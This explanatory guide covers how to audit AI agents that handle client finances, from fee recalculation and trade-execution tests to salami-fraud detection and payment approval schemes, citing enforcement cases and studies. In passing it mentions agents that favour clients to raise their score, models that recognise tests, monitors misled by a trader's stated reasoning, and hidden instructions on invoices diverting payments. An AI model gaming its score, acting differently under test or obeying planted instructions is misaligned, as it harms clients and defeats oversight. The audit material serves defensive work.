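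Clients can do some of this checking if they receive the figures. According to Holland & Knight (2025), the SEC alleged that clients of the adviser New Line Capital paid about $125,000 above a 2% cap in their agreements. The SEC asked the court to bar the adviser from taking payment from any client who does not get an itemised invoice every quarter. For a client of the example firm, one line would be enough: "$50,000 × 0.50% ÷ 12 = $20.83".

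### When the client's instruction was vague

Sometimes the arithmetic is correct but the client disputes whether the agent had permission to spend the money. For example, a client might tell the agent, "Get the leak fixed as soon as you can," and then complain that the $540 it paid out was too much.

| Charge | Amount | Who receives it | Did the client agree to it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repair | $400 | Plumber | Yes, the client asked for it |
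| Same-day call-out | $80 | Plumber | Probably, because the client wanted it done fast |
| One-year maintenance plan | $45 | Plumber | No, the repair did not require it |
| "Arrangement fee" | $15 | Provider | No, the contract contains no such fee |

The checker should first look at who received each charge. If it was the provider, only the contract counts as evidence that the client agreed to it. The provider wrote the contract and runs the agent, so it should not be able to treat a client's loosely worded request as consent to a new fee. If the contract is unclear, American and British courts often interpret a standard term against the company that drafted it.

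When a charge goes to a third party, the checker has to decide what a reasonable person would have understood from the client's words, and whether the job needed the charge. The law treats human agents similarly, because permission to do a job normally includes the ordinary steps needed to do it. It is still uncertain how far courts will apply that reasoning to software.

The evidence should be the client's exact message, not a later note by the agent that the "client approved emergency call-out". The $80 is easier to defend if the client knowingly paid a similar call-out charge last winter, but a client who overlooked a charge has not accepted it. It also matters whether the agent could have asked first. With water coming through the ceiling at night and no reply from the client, the agent had a good reason to go ahead with the call-out, but it could have left the maintenance plan until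 morning.

An unrequested charge is harder to judge when it leaves the client better off. A client might tell the agent to "keep my bills down", and the agent might hire a $30-a-month service that cuts the client's phone bill by $50. The checker should record the $30 as not agreed, because the client never chose to take on a new monthly payment and the saving may not last as long as the subscription. It should also note the saving beside the charge, since some people would say that the client asked for lower bills and got them, and whoever settles the dispute can then take both into account. The client can avoid such disputes by adding a rule to the mandate that any new recurring charge needs approval.

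## Finding losses hidden in trades and product choices

A client can pay exactly the agreed fee, have every bill go to the right company, and still lose money to someone else. The agent might buy at a poor price, trade too often, or give another account the better trades. It might also leave cash where the provider profits from it, or pick a fund because it pays a commission. The custodian's ledger is accurate in all five cases, so the checker has to compare what the agent did with what it could have done.

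| How the client loses | What to measure | Data the checker needs |
|---|---|---|
| Poor execution price | Price paid against the market price when the order arrived | Order time from the gateway, price from the custodian, market prices from an unconnected data company |
| Too much trading | Yearly purchases and yearly costs, each divided by the average balance | The custodian's list of trades and charges |
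| Better trades go to a favoured account | Each account's gains and losses on the day of the trade | Time of each trade, time someone assigned it to an account, closing price |
| Idle cash that profits the provider | Share of the account in low-interest cash, and the interest lost | Daily cash balances, rates at other banks, the owner of the bank |
| Product chosen for its commission | Yearly cost of the product against comparable ones | Products available that day, their charges, commissions paid |

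### Prices slightly worse than the market's

A common benchmark is the midpoint, which lies halfway between the highest price any buyer is offering and the lowest price any seller will accept when the order reaches the broker. For a purchase, the formula is:

cost in basis points = (price paid − midpoint) ÷ midpoint × 10,000

For a sale, the part in brackets becomes the midpoint minus the price received. If the agent buys $2,000 of a share fund at $100.05 a unit when the midpoint is $100.00, the cost is 5 basis points, or $1. Buyers normally pay a little more than the midpoint, so the checker should look for costs above those of other brokers on similar orders. The broker may keep the excess or share it with the provider in return for the business.

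The benchmark does not capture the cost of delay. If the client asks for a purchase at ten o'clock and the agent sends the order at noon, after the price has risen, the trade can still look fair. The checker should also compare the price paid with the midpoint at the time of the client's instruction.

Suppose clients lose a hidden 5 basis points on every trade. Individual results scatter widely around that average because prices move before each trade goes through. If the standard deviation, the usual measure of scatter, is 50 basis points, the average of n trades will typically be off by about 50 ÷ √n. After a year with 24 trades, that is about 10 basis points, or twice the cost that the checker is trying to find. The number of trades needed is:

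n = ((1.645 + 0.842) × 50 ÷ 5)² ≈ 620

The 1.645 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5% when there is no hidden cost. The 0.842 gives the checker an 80% chance of detecting the hidden cost if there is one. A client making 24 trades a year would need about 26 years to reach 620 trades, so a clean result after one year provides almost no evidence that the prices were fair.

The example firm's 10,000 clients would make 240,000 such trades a year, or about 950 each trading day. A checker who pools these trades could have enough data before the market closes on the first day. At $2,000 a trade, the hidden cost is $24 a year for each client and $240,000 a year across all of them. Clients can't run this test because they don't see one another's trades, so the provider has to give the pooled data to an independent checker.

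The one-day figure assumes that each trade provides independent evidence. If the agent buys a fund for 1,000 clients in a single order at a single price, those 1,000 trades count as only one observation. At 30 such orders a day, the test would take about a month.

Pooling can also hide a loss that falls on only a few clients. If 500 of the 10,000 clients lose 5 basis points per trade, the average loss across the firm is a quarter of a basis point, and the checker would need about a year of everyone's trades to detect it. If those 500 clients share a broker, testing their trades separately would detect the loss in less than three weeks. The checker should therefore run the test for the whole firm and again for each broker and type of investment.

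### Too much trading

Even at fair prices, an agent that trades too often costs the client money. Churning means trading in a client's account mainly to earn commissions. Checkers look for it with two ratios:

turnover = purchases in a year ÷ average balance

cost-to-equity ratio = trading costs and fees in a year ÷ average balance

The cost-to-equity ratio is the return the client needs to break even. American regulators have often treated a turnover above 6, or a cost-to-equity ratio above 20%, as a sign of excessive trading.

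Those thresholds date from a time when brokers charged large commissions, and they fit AI agents poorly. Suppose an agent replaces everything in a $50,000 account on each of 250 trading days. Its turnover is 250. It buys and sells $25 million of investments, which costs the client $2,500 at 1 basis point per trade. With the $250 fee, the cost-to-equity ratio is 5.5%, far below 20%. But the client would need a 5.5% return just to break even, while a cash account would have paid 3.3% without any trading.

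A checker should therefore compare both ratios with what the mandate requires. A client with a fifth of the account in share funds and the rest in cash needs few trades. High turnover can have an innocent cause, such as a large deposit that the agent had to invest, so the checker should leave out purchases the client asked for and transfers between cash accounts. If the client pays for the agent by the token, as Robinhood plans for most of its agents, those charges belong in the cost-to-equity ratio too.

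### Winning trades in a favoured account

An adviser can place trades for several clients through one shared account at a broker and decide later which client gets which trade. The adviser can then wait to see which trades gain value and assign them to a favoured account, a practice known as cherry-picking. The other clients' statements show real trades at real prices, so nothing on them looks wrong.

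To look for it, the checker works out how much each trade gained or lost between the time of the trade and the end of that day, then totals these first-day results for each account. Suppose two accounts should each receive half of all trades, but 60 of the 80 winning trades go to account A. If every winning trade had an even chance of going to either account, the probability would be:

P(60 or more of 80) = (C(80,60) + C(80,61) + … + C(80,80)) ÷ 2⁸⁰ ≈ 0.0000043

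Here C(80,60) is the number of ways to choose 60 trades out of 80. The result is about 1 in 233,000. If the checker had no reason to suspect account A beforehand, the better figure is about 1 in 117,000, because a split favouring account B would have looked just as suspicious.

The calculation can go wrong in several ways. If account A also received three-quarters of the losing trades, it just traded more. If the agent assigned the winning trades in 20 batches of four, the calculation should use 15 batches out of 20, which has a probability of about 1 in 48. Comparing more accounts also produces more extreme splits by chance. The example firm's clients form about 50 million pairs, so if each pair had 80 winning trades to share, about 430 pairs would show a split at least as uneven as 60 to 20.

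The example firm can remove most of the opportunity by having its gateway reject any order that does not already name the client accounts and each account's share of the order.

The SEC's investigators and economists search advisers' trading records for this pattern. The first resulting case was against Mark Welhouse, the owner of a Wisconsin advisory firm. In another action in April 2016, the SEC showed that an adviser's own accounts gained an average of 0.26% on the first day while client accounts lost 1.02%, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog (2017).

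A much larger case concerned Ken Leech, a bond trader at the Californian firm Western Asset. According to the SEC's *Complaint* (2024), he usually began trading at about 5 a.m. and told his assistant at about 1 p.m. which portfolios should receive most of the day's trades. By then the futures exchange had set its closing prices. The SEC alleged that between January 2021 and October 2023 he gave favoured portfolios more than $600 million in net first-day gains and others more than $600 million in net first-day losses. The favoured portfolios, mostly in Macro Opportunities, a strategy Leech had created, had a net first-day gain in each of 34 consecutive months.

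When a trade gained more than $1 million on its first day and Leech assigned all of it to one group of portfolios, he chose the favoured group over 90% of the time. The SEC put the probability that chance explained the difference in returns at less than one in a trillion. It said Leech had a motive because each dollar in Macro Opportunities could bring Western Asset about four times as much revenue as a dollar in the other strategies, and his bonus depended on the firm's profits.

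The SEC said the difference in size between the two groups made the pattern harder to notice. In mid-2021, Macro Opportunities held about $13 billion and the two main disfavoured strategies held about $166 billion. A $600 million loss is about 0.36% of the larger sum, and it built up over almost three years. Most of the gains and losses were also unrealised, because Leech had not closed the positions by the end of the day.

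### What a tiny probability leaves open

A probability of one in a trillion rules out luck, but uneven results can have other causes. Leech's lawyer, Jonathan Sack, said the SEC had ignored basic differences between the bond strategies and that first-day results were irrelevant to managing them, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Bond trader at Pasadena firm shunted $600 million to favored portfolios* (2024). If the two strategies had needed different investments, their results could have differed without cherry-picking.

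The SEC tried to rule this out with several comparisons. One portfolio in a disfavoured strategy often received the better trades too, so strategy alone could not explain which portfolios got them. On many days, Leech split some trades evenly between the groups while assigning other trades in the same investment to only one group.

A more convincing comparison used one of Leech's seven brokers, which assigned his trades to Macro Opportunities by default. Those trades did not tend to have first-day gains. The trader, the strategy and the period were the same, but he had little freedom to choose a portfolio after seeing the price. In October 2023, Western Asset stopped him from trading for the disfavoured portfolios, so all his trades went to the favoured ones. Over the next nine months, their first-day results fell to roughly break-even. This second comparison is weaker because market conditions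 may also have changed.

Together, these comparisons are good evidence that the late assignment of trades caused the gap, but they can't show what Leech intended. In June 2026, after jury selection had begun, prosecutors agreed to drop all the cherry-picking fraud charges, and Leech pleaded guilty to obstructing an SEC proceeding, according to Cleary Gottlieb (2026), one of the law firms that defended him. Stempel reports that prosecutors had accused Leech of lying under oath when he said he had an allocation in mind as he placed his orders (*Kenneth Leech, ancien gestionnaire vedette de fonds obligataires américains, plaide coupable d'entrave*).

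Western Asset agreed to a $100 million penalty without admitting wrongdoing. *SEC Seeks Final Judgment Against Former Western Asset Co-CIO Ken Leech* (Newsfile, 2026) reports that Leech agreed in October to pay $3 million, subject to court approval and also without admitting the SEC's allegations. No jury decided whether the statistics proved fraud.

Other defendants have challenged the statistical evidence. In *United States Securities and Exchange Commission v. Paris et al* (2022), an Illinois case over an alleged $630,000 in cherry-picked gains, the defendants asked the court to dismiss the claims, arguing mainly that the claims rested only on inferences from trading data.

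When an AI agent handles the trades, there are more possible explanations for why some clients get better prices than others. Suppose the example firm's software fills clients' buy orders in alphabetical order, and prices tend to rise during the morning. Clients near the start of the alphabet will then usually get better prices, a pattern that is very unlikely to arise by chance even though nobody intended it. The same pattern could appear because the provider told the agent to favour its best-paying clients, or because the agent found that favouring them improved its score.

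The checker can narrow down the possible causes with an experiment, such as filling accounts' orders in a random sequence for a month. If the gap disappears, the original sequence was the cause. The provider still has to explain who chose it and why.

### Cash that earns money for the provider

A bank that holds a client's cash can lend it out and keep the difference between the interest it earns and the interest it pays the client. If the bank belongs to the provider's group, the provider has a reason to keep more of each account in cash.

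The SEC brought a case of this kind over Schwab Intelligent Portfolios, a robo-adviser (an automated service that chooses investments for clients). According to the SEC's *Schwab Subsidiaries Misled Robo-Adviser Clients about Absence of Hidden Fees* (2022), three Charles Schwab subsidiaries advertised the service as having no advisory or hidden fees. They told clients that a "disciplined portfolio construction methodology" determined how much cash their portfolios held. But Schwab's own data showed that under most market conditions, holding that cash would leave clients with less money for the same amount of risk.

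Schwab moved the cash to its own bank, lent it out and kept the difference in interest. According to the SEC, Schwab did not disclose to clients between March 2015 and November 2018 that this lowered their returns. The subsidiaries agreed to pay about $52 million in returned profits and interest and a $135 million penalty, $187 million in total, without admitting or denying the findings. Recalculating the advisory fee would not have revealed the clients' loss.

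To check for this, the checker can use:

lost interest = idle cash × (rate available elsewhere − rate paid)

The checker should judge the share of cash against the mandate. The example firm's sample mandate keeps at least 80% of the account in cash, so the main concern is which bank holds it. A client whose agent leaves $7,500 in an account paying 0.1% interest instead of 3.3% loses $240 a year, almost as much as the $250 yearly fee. If agents made the same choice for all 10,000 clients, the clients would lose $2.4 million a year.

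The checker should not count cash that the client needs for bills in the next few weeks, and the alternative account must be as safe and as easy to withdraw from. Cash that the agent could have invested in shares is harder to judge. Shares may fall, so the checker should not count holding cash as a loss just because the market later rose. A fairer test uses the provider's own forecasts from the time of the decision. If those forecasts showed that clients would probably do better with less cash at the same risk, the provider has to explain why it held so much cash.

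### Products that pay a commission

Suppose two funds track the same share index. One charges 0.05% a year and the other 0.25%, and only the more expensive fund pays the provider a commission. If the agent puts $10,000 of each client's money into that fund, each client loses $20 a year, and the example firm's clients together lose $200,000 a year.

The checker needs the list of products available on the day of the choice, because a cheaper fund may have opened later. The checker should also compare the provider's list with the wider market. If the provider left a cheaper fund off the list, the agent may still have chosen the best product available to it.

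People can reasonably disagree about which products are comparable. Two funds that follow the same index are close substitutes, but a provider can usually find some difference between two loans or two actively managed funds. To limit disputes, the checker should set criteria, such as the same type of investment, similar risk and equal access to the money, before looking at the agent's choices. The checker can then count how often the agent chose a product that paid commission when a cheaper comparable one was available.

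A high count still does not show that the commission was the reason. The more expensive fund might appear first on the list, or the agent might have read more about it. The provider can test this by giving a copy of the agent the same client files but moving the commission to the other fund. If the copy then favours the other fund, the commission is probably the cause. If its choices stay the same, the next test can change the order of the list. The copy must receive the same instructions as the working agent, since the provider may have written the preference into them.

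### Language models against a simple statistical model

A provider might ask a second AI system to read the trading records and flag suspicious patterns. In *ReguSim*, Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested how well four language models could do this. They generated artificial trading records with churning and four kinds of market manipulation. Each model saw a marked trade with up to four trades on either side, and had to decide whether the marked trade belonged to the pattern. Half of the 900 marked trades did.

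The researchers also tested a set of fixed rules and a logistic regression, a simple statistical model that estimates a probability from a weighted sum of features. The regression used 17 features of the same trades. The researchers had trained it on 900 other trades labelled with the correct answers, while the language models had no such examples.

The table gives each system's F1 score, which combines the share of its alerts that were correct with the share of bad trades it found. A perfect score is 100%.

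| Pattern | GPT-6 Astra | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Claude Fable | Kimi K3 | Fixed rules | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Churning | 66.4 | 65.2 | 80.0 | 68.0 | 85.3 | 88.0 |
| Wash trading (buying and selling to oneself) | 66.7 | 69.0 | 73.4 | 69.6 | 76.4 | 81.3 |
| Spoofing (placing large orders, then cancelling them) | 80.6 | 75.9 | 83.5 | 74.9 | 83.4 | 100.0 |
| Pump and dump (pushing a price up, then selling) | 36.6 | 43.5 | 45.5 | 71.4 | 51.8 | 76.8 |
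| Marking the close (trading to move the closing price) | 52.5 | 58.5 | 67.7 | 70.5 | 53.1 | 100.0 |
| Overall | 60.6 | 62.4 | 70.0 | 70.9 | 70.0 | 89.2 |

Because half of the trades were bad, a checker that flagged every trade would score 66.7%. Two of the four language models scored below that overall, and the other two scored only slightly above it. On churning, Claude Fable was the only model clearly better than flagging everything, and the fixed rules beat it.

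In another version of the test, the models also relied on account names that revealed each trader's role. When the researchers replaced these with neutral names but kept the trades identical, the models' overall F1 scores fell by 8 to 18 percentage points. Real accounts do not have such revealing names, so the lower scores are a better guide to how the models would perform on them.

The regression's lead would probably be smaller on real data. Its perfect scores on two patterns suggest that the artificial records were regular enough to learn almost completely from examples. The language models also had no information about where each trading period ended, which made marking the close harder for them to judge. A real provider may have few confirmed cases of churning to train a regression on. But the provider can calculate turnover and cost-to-equity ratios for all 10,000 accounts without any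 training, then have a language model or a person review the unusual ones.

Luo and colleagues also tested whether a trader's explanation could mislead the model checking its orders, using 128 orders that broke a trading rule or exceeded what the account could support. Claude Fable wrongly accepted eight when it saw only the rules, the account and the order. When it also saw the trader's reasoning and claim to have followed the rules, it accepted 19. Adding an instruction to explicitly check the order reduced this to two. The differences for the other three models were small enough to be chance. At the example firm, a model that reviews trades should therefore judge each one from the custodian's data before it sees the agent's explanation.

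## Finding small sums taken from many accounts

Security specialists call skimming small sums from many accounts salami fraud. Kabay's *Salami Fraud* gives two explanations for the name: the thief cuts slices too thin to notice, or builds something large out of scraps. The custodian's ledger covers every client's account, so a checker can find losses that individual clients might miss, but only by making the right comparison.

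### Legends and documented cases

In the best-known story of this kind of theft, a bank's programmer calculates interest to a fraction of a cent, rounds each customer's interest down and sends the leftover fractions to his own account. This may never have happened. According to a 1989 investigators' manual from the US government's Office of Justice Programs, the scheme was often discussed, but no case had been proven. In a 2007 blog post, *The first salami attack?*, the security writer Adam Shostack asked readers for the earliest documented theft of small sums from many accounts. They pointed him to Thomas Whiteside's 1978 book *Computer Capers*, and one reader had already searched for a documented case without finding one.

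Snopes' *The Salami Technique* quotes Whiteside's story of a thief at an unnamed bank who took 20 or 30 cents at a time from 300 accounts, never more than three times a year from the same one. He would have made at most $270 a year, which seems too little to justify the risk.

Better-documented cases usually involve larger sums from each victim. In 1993, according to Kabay, prosecutors charged four executives of a Florida car-rental franchise with defrauding at least 47,000 customers. The billing program allegedly overstated the size of each car's fuel tank by five gallons, so customers who returned a car without filling it paid $2 to $15 too much.

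In 2010 the FTC, the American consumer protection agency, obtained a court order to halt a scheme that had allegedly put over $10 million in false charges on more than a million payment cards. The operators charged each card once, for between 20 cents and $10. Most cardholders missed the charge or thought it too small to dispute. According to IEEE Spectrum, cardholders disputed 78,724 of the 1.35 million charges made over four years, or about 6%. That was still an average of nearly 800 disputes for each of the roughly 100 bogus companies involved.

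In November 2025 attackers took more than $100 million from Balancer, a cryptocurrency trading system, by exploiting code that rounded in the wrong direction. The money was taken suddenly from shared pools, not skimmed in small sums as in the legend of theft by rounding. Trail of Bits' *Balancer hack analysis and guidance for the DeFi ecosystem* (2025) explains that the security firm had reported the flaw in a related part of the system in 2021, but marked its severity as "undetermined" because it could not tell whether anyone could exploit the error there. A provider that finds a rounding error in its agent's software should fix it without waiting for proof that it can cause a large loss.

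### The fuel pumps that passed inspection

In 1995, drivers in the Los Angeles area began complaining that fuel stations owned by Mepco Oil were cheating them. Some said they had paid for more fuel than their tanks could hold. Inspectors ran their standard test, pumping five or ten gallons into a calibrated container. The pumps passed, but drivers kept complaining.

Investigators then pumped random amounts undercover, and this time they received 7% to 25% less fuel than the display showed, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Inspectors Make Sure Drivers Get Their Fair Share at the Pumps*. Prosecutors accused four men of reprogramming the chips in 140 pumps at 12 stations. The altered pumps were accurate at five and ten gallons, as Kabay also reports. The Christian Science Monitor's *Keeping Tabs on Weights and Measures That Don't Add Up* puts the average loss at about $1 per driver and the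 total at about $1 million. Mepco and its president paid $640,000 to settle a civil case without admitting liability. The criminal charges were still pending in 1999.

A surprise visit would not have exposed the pumps if the inspectors had still pumped five or ten gallons. The example firm's checker could fail in the same way if it always tested the fee on a $50,000 account or looked only at payments above $100. IEEE Spectrum reports a similar weakness in card payments, where fraudsters reportedly knew that most detection systems ignored charges under $10.

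The checker should therefore choose payments at random from the custodian's full list, after the month has closed, and tell neither the provider nor the agent which ones. Every payment, however small, should have some chance of being chosen. The checker can also open a few test accounts. These should look like ordinary clients' accounts, with uneven balances such as $48,713.29, because models sometimes recognise a test, as Claude Fable 5.2 did in the vending-machine simulation.

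### Rounding a million entries

Suppose the example firm's software calculates each of its 1 million monthly entries to a fraction of a cent and then rounds it. Slate's *The deadly consequences of rounding errors* (2019) gives the example of a salary payment of $145.459, which becomes $145.46 if rounded to the nearest cent and $145.45 if rounded down.

With fair rounding, each entry is off by up to half a cent in either direction, and most of the errors cancel out. If every fraction of a cent is equally likely, the total error typically varies by:

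√(1,000,000 ÷ 12) ≈ 289 cents, or $2.89

The 12 appears because an error spread evenly over a one-cent range has a variance, the standard measure of spread, of one-twelfth. If the software always rounds down, each entry loses half a cent on average, and nothing cancels:

1,000,000 × 0.5 cents = $5,000

Clients are unlikely to notice this, because each loses less than a cent per entry, or about 50 cents a month over a hundred entries. A checker can find the loss by recalculating each entry without rounding, subtracting the amount in the ledger and adding up the differences. The $5,000 total is about 1,700 times the typical variation under fair rounding.

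Checking a ledger's total doesn't reveal stolen fractions of a cent if the thief's account is in the same ledger. The Office of Justice Programs manual gives an example of 18 accounts earning 2.6% interest, where a dishonest programmer collects the fractions in one of the accounts. The balances add up to $3,379.91, exactly as they would under honest rounding. The only sign of the theft is that the programmer's account has 2.6 cents too much, while every other account is within a cent of its correct balance.

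The checker should therefore add up the differences for each account as well as for the whole firm. When the manual appeared, balancing every account over a long period was a "monumental and expensive task". Ordinary software can now do it for 10,000 accounts every night, and an account with an unexplained $5,000 would appear at the top of the list.

Errors that mostly go in one direction can be suspicious even if each is small enough to excuse. In July 2008, Texas inspectors tested 1,701 pumps at SunMart stores and found that 985 gave less than a full gallon, according to Claims Journal (2010). If each pump had been equally likely to give too much or too little, about 850 would have given too little, and chance would rarely have raised that number above about 890.

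A jury awarded Texas $30 million. The stores' owner denied wrongdoing, and its lawyer said the jury had "disregarded tolerances, long recognized by law", according to the ABA Journal's *Texas Jury Awards $30M in Case Over Miscalibrated Gas Pumps*. A legal tolerance is a reasonable defence for one pump, but it does not explain why so many were wrong in the same direction. That pattern alone cannot prove intent, since one technician could have set many pumps slightly wrong by mistake.

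### How much a random sample finds

Kabay wrote in 2002 that the only hope of catching salami frauds was for random audits to pick up a pattern. Random audits work well when the fault is common. If the example firm overcharges every client by one basis point, the checker will find the error by correctly recalculating any one client's fee.

Rare diversions are much harder to find. Suppose the agent diverts 20 of its 100,000 monthly payments. The chance that a random sample includes at least one of them is approximately:

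chance = 1 − (1 − sample size ÷ 100,000)²⁰

| Payments in the sample | Chance of including a diverted payment | Time needed at one minute each |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 6% | 5 hours |
| 1,000 | 18% | 17 hours |
| 5,000 | 64% | 83 hours |
| 13,900 | 95% | 232 hours |

A sample of 300 would miss the scheme in 94 months out of 100. Even when the sample includes a diverted payment, the reviewer still has to recognise it, which may take longer than a minute if the invoice looks genuine.

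The checker can improve the odds by sampling more heavily where diversion is most likely. If 2,000 of the month's payments went to recipients new to the client, and all 20 diverted payments were among them, a sample of 300 from that group would have a 96% chance of including at least one. A smaller random sample of the remaining payments would still be worthwhile, in case the checker has guessed wrong.

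Software can instead compare all 100,000 payments with each client's list of approved account numbers in seconds. If the 20 payments went to an account that the clients had not approved, this check finds all of them. Hua and colleagues point out that the result depends on the payment, not on how someone persuaded the agent to make it. The software can detect an unapproved account number without interpreting the hidden instruction or Morse code message that led to the payment.

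Matching won't detect overcharging by an approved recipient, or a thief's account that someone has added to the approved list. It makes sense to match every payment and use the random sample to check the list and the invoices. For each sampled payment, the reviewer can ask the client whether they approved the recipient, and ask a supplier, such as a plumber, whether they sent the bill.

### Why most alarms are false

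A provider might also buy a detector that gives each payment a score for how suspicious it looks. Suppose the detector catches 90% of diverted payments and wrongly flags only 1% of legitimate ones. Applied to the example firm's month, it gives these results:

| | Diverted payments | Legitimate payments | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 18 | About 1,000 | About 1,018 |
| Not flagged | 2 | About 98,980 | About 98,982 |
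| Total | 20 | 99,980 | 100,000 |

Fewer than 2% of the alarms are real, because legitimate payments outnumber diverted ones by about 5,000 to one. At ten minutes each, the alarms would take about 170 hours a month to investigate. A reviewer who closes fifty false alarms in a row may well close the next one without checking it properly.

Adding detectors can increase false alarms. In *Agentic Commerce Bench*, Srivastava and Paul (2026) found that seven detectors, each set to flag 10% of payments, together flagged 47%. They therefore set one limit for the whole system, aiming to flag no more than 10% of honest activity. In the main test, the system flagged 6.5% of honest activity, which would mean about 6,500 false alarms a month for the example firm.

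The test covered 20 kinds of fraud in artificial payment records based on real agents' purchases. Srivastava and Paul work for Gordon AI and tested their own detectors, so they had little reason to make the results look bad, but the system did no better than chance on eight of the 20 kinds. When a genuine seller charged 15% to 70% more than the price it had quoted, the system flagged only 3% of cases. About one in seven honest purchases also cost over 15% more than the quote, so the system could not catch smaller overcharges without also stopping many legitimate purchases.

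Most kinds of fraud had only about 30 cases, so modest differences between the scores mean little. The purchases were also much smaller than household bills, with a median payment of $0.007. A human review cost 143 times as much, or about $1. At that price, the example firm would spend about $1,018 reviewing alarms to find 18 diversions, which would total $360 if each was $20. The review could still be worthwhile if it stopped the scheme from continuing for years, but the firm has good reason to look for a cheaper method.

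### Grouping by recipient

Diverted payments often go to the same recipient, while false alarms tend to be scattered across many recipients. Suppose the example firm's 100,000 payments go to 5,000 recipients, 20 payments to each, and one recipient gets all 20 diverted payments. With a 1% false-alarm rate, an honest recipient will usually have no alarms, and only about one in 1,000 will have three or more. The checker can therefore review only the recipients with at least three alarms.

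This leaves about five honest recipients and the thief's account, which will probably have about 18 alarms. The checker reviews about six recipients instead of about 1,018 payments, and is almost as likely to find the scheme.

Some recipients receive many more payments than others, so the checker should compare each recipient's number of alarms with its number of payments. If 1% of payments set off false alarms, an electricity company that receives 5,000 payments would have about 50. A price rise could also set off alarms for all the company's customers at once, but the checker could explain them all by checking the new prices once.

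Grouping works less well when the money goes to many recipients. In Srivastava and Paul's test, the system flagged none of the 27 cases in which payments rotated among recipients. The operators of the card scheme used more than 100 merchant accounts, but the money passed through 16 dummy companies. The checker should therefore also group recipients by owner, bank account and address. A recipient that opened last month and has already received $20 from each of several hundred unrelated clients warrants a call, even if no single payment triggered an alert.

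### Running totals over time

Under the sample mandate, the custodian adds up each day's payments to enforce the daily cap. In *Compositional Policy Violations*, Kurady, Grandhi and colleagues (2026) argue that checking single payments more accurately could not replace such a total, because each payment can be within its own limit while the total exceeds its limit.

Totals kept over longer periods can also reveal overcharging by an approved supplier. Suppose a supplier adds $1 to the monthly bills of 100 clients, and each honest bill typically differs by $10 from what the checker expects. The overcharge grows in proportion to the number of bills, while the typical variation in the total grows only with its square root:

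typical variation = $10 × √(number of bills)

| Time | Bills | Total overcharge | Typical variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 100 | $100 | $100 |
| 4 months | 400 | $400 | $200 |
| 12 months | 1,200 | $1,200 | $346 |

After one month, the overcharge is no larger than ordinary variation. After a year, the total overcharge is about three and a half times the ordinary variation for that period, and chance becomes an unlikely explanation. This calculation assumes that the bills vary independently, but a cold winter would raise everyone's heating bills together. The checker should therefore compare the clients with similar customers of other suppliers before accusing anyone.

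The checker also has to choose what to compare the total with. If the expected bill is an average of recent bills, a supplier that raises its charges slowly will raise the average too. Srivastava and Paul warn that a patient seller can shift a detector's baseline in this way. A contract or published price list is a better reference because past overcharges do not change it.

At the example firm, the checker should keep a separate running total for each client, each recipient and each type of charge. These totals should carry over from month to month, because otherwise a scheme that takes $100 a month would never look larger than $100. A total that keeps growing in one direction needs an explanation even while it is small. Kabay describes how Cliff Stoll investigated a 75-cent difference between two computer accounting systems at the Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory and discovered an intruder.

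### Where digit tests help

In many collections of financial figures, more amounts begin with 1 than with any other digit. Benford's law describes this pattern:

share beginning with digit d = log₁₀(1 + 1 ÷ d)

Benford's law predicts that about 30.1% of amounts begin with the digit 1, 17.6% with 2 and 4.6% with 9. It works best for amounts that range from a few dollars to many thousands and are not set by a fixed price or limit. People who invent figures often fail to reproduce the pattern, so auditors use it to choose records for a closer look.

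The test can reveal a large cluster of unusual amounts. If an agent needs approval for payments above $1,000, someone might split larger bills into payments just below the limit. If 2,000 of the example firm's 100,000 payments were between $950 and $999, and the rest followed Benford's law, the share of amounts beginning with 9 would rise from 4.6% to about 6.5%. The checker would then look at those payments, some of which might be genuine rents of $950.

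Twenty diverted payments are far too few for a first-digit test to detect. If all 20 began with 2, they would raise that digit's share by less than 0.02 percentage points, while chance alone typically moves it by about 0.12 points. The example firm's ordinary, correct fees would also fail the test, because 10,000 charges of $20.83 all begin with 2.

Some widespread thefts barely change how often each digit appears, but can be found by recalculating the amounts. If a provider raises every fee by 4%, amounts that followed Benford's law before will still follow it. Always rounding down also leaves the last digit of the cents about equally likely to be anything from 0 to 9.

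Checkers also look for round numbers, because an invented charge is more likely to be exactly $500 than $501.85. But genuine ledgers also contain many round amounts, and the Journal of Accountancy warns that the fraudulent ones look much like the rest. The test is more useful for charges that should come from a calculation. If the agent describes a monthly charge of exactly $20.00 as 0.50% a year on a balance of $48,713.29, the checker can calculate that the fee should have been $20.30 and ask where the round figure came from, even though this client paid too little.

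## Reviewing the agent's decisions and explanations

Most checks on ledgers, fees and trades find missing money after it has left the account. Reviewing the agent's decisions can stop a payment before it leaves, which matters most for wire transfers and other payments that are hard to reverse. It can also show what caused a loss, for example whether an unexplained $20 charge came from a hidden instruction on an invoice or from the provider's own settings.

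### Choosing which payments need approval

Approving every payment at the example firm would take about ten full-time reviewers. The table compares this with two narrower schemes. It assumes that each month 2,000 payments go to recipients new to the client, 5,000 exceed $1,000, and the fee changes for 100 clients.

| A person approves... | Requests a month | Time at one minute each | What can leave without review |
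|---|---|---|---|
| Every payment | 100,000 | 1,667 hours | Nothing, though a tired reviewer may approve without reading |
| Payments above $1,000 | 5,000 | 83 hours | A $20 service charge, or $900 to a stranger |
| New recipients and changed fees only | 2,100 | 35 hours | A duplicate or inflated bill from a known supplier |

A threshold, like a cap, does not stop skimming. The last scheme covers the fewest payments but is better at stopping theft by outsiders, since a thief's account is usually new to the client. At five minutes each, its 2,100 requests would take 175 hours to review, about one person's working month. Five minutes is long enough to telephone a supplier on a publicly listed number. The firm could also review payments above $1,000 to known recipients, which would catch large duplicate bills and would take at most another 83 hours. Only the client should approve a changed fee,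 as under the sample mandate.

*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a more general scheme in which software first refuses any action that breaks a fixed rule, then approves low-risk actions and sends the rest to a person. The software sorts actions by how easily someone could undo them and how much damage a mistake would do. At the example firm, it could approve a transfer between two of a client's own accounts, while a wire to a new foreign account would go to a person. The scheme depends on correct sorting, because nobody will review a risky payment that the software has marked as low-risk.

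### How carefully people approve requests

These schemes work only if reviewers recognise bad payments, and recent studies suggest that they often don't. In an experiment described in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 1,053 paid testers worked with the company's programming agent, which asked for permission before running commands. Partway through, the researchers replaced one of the requested commands with a clearly dangerous one. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

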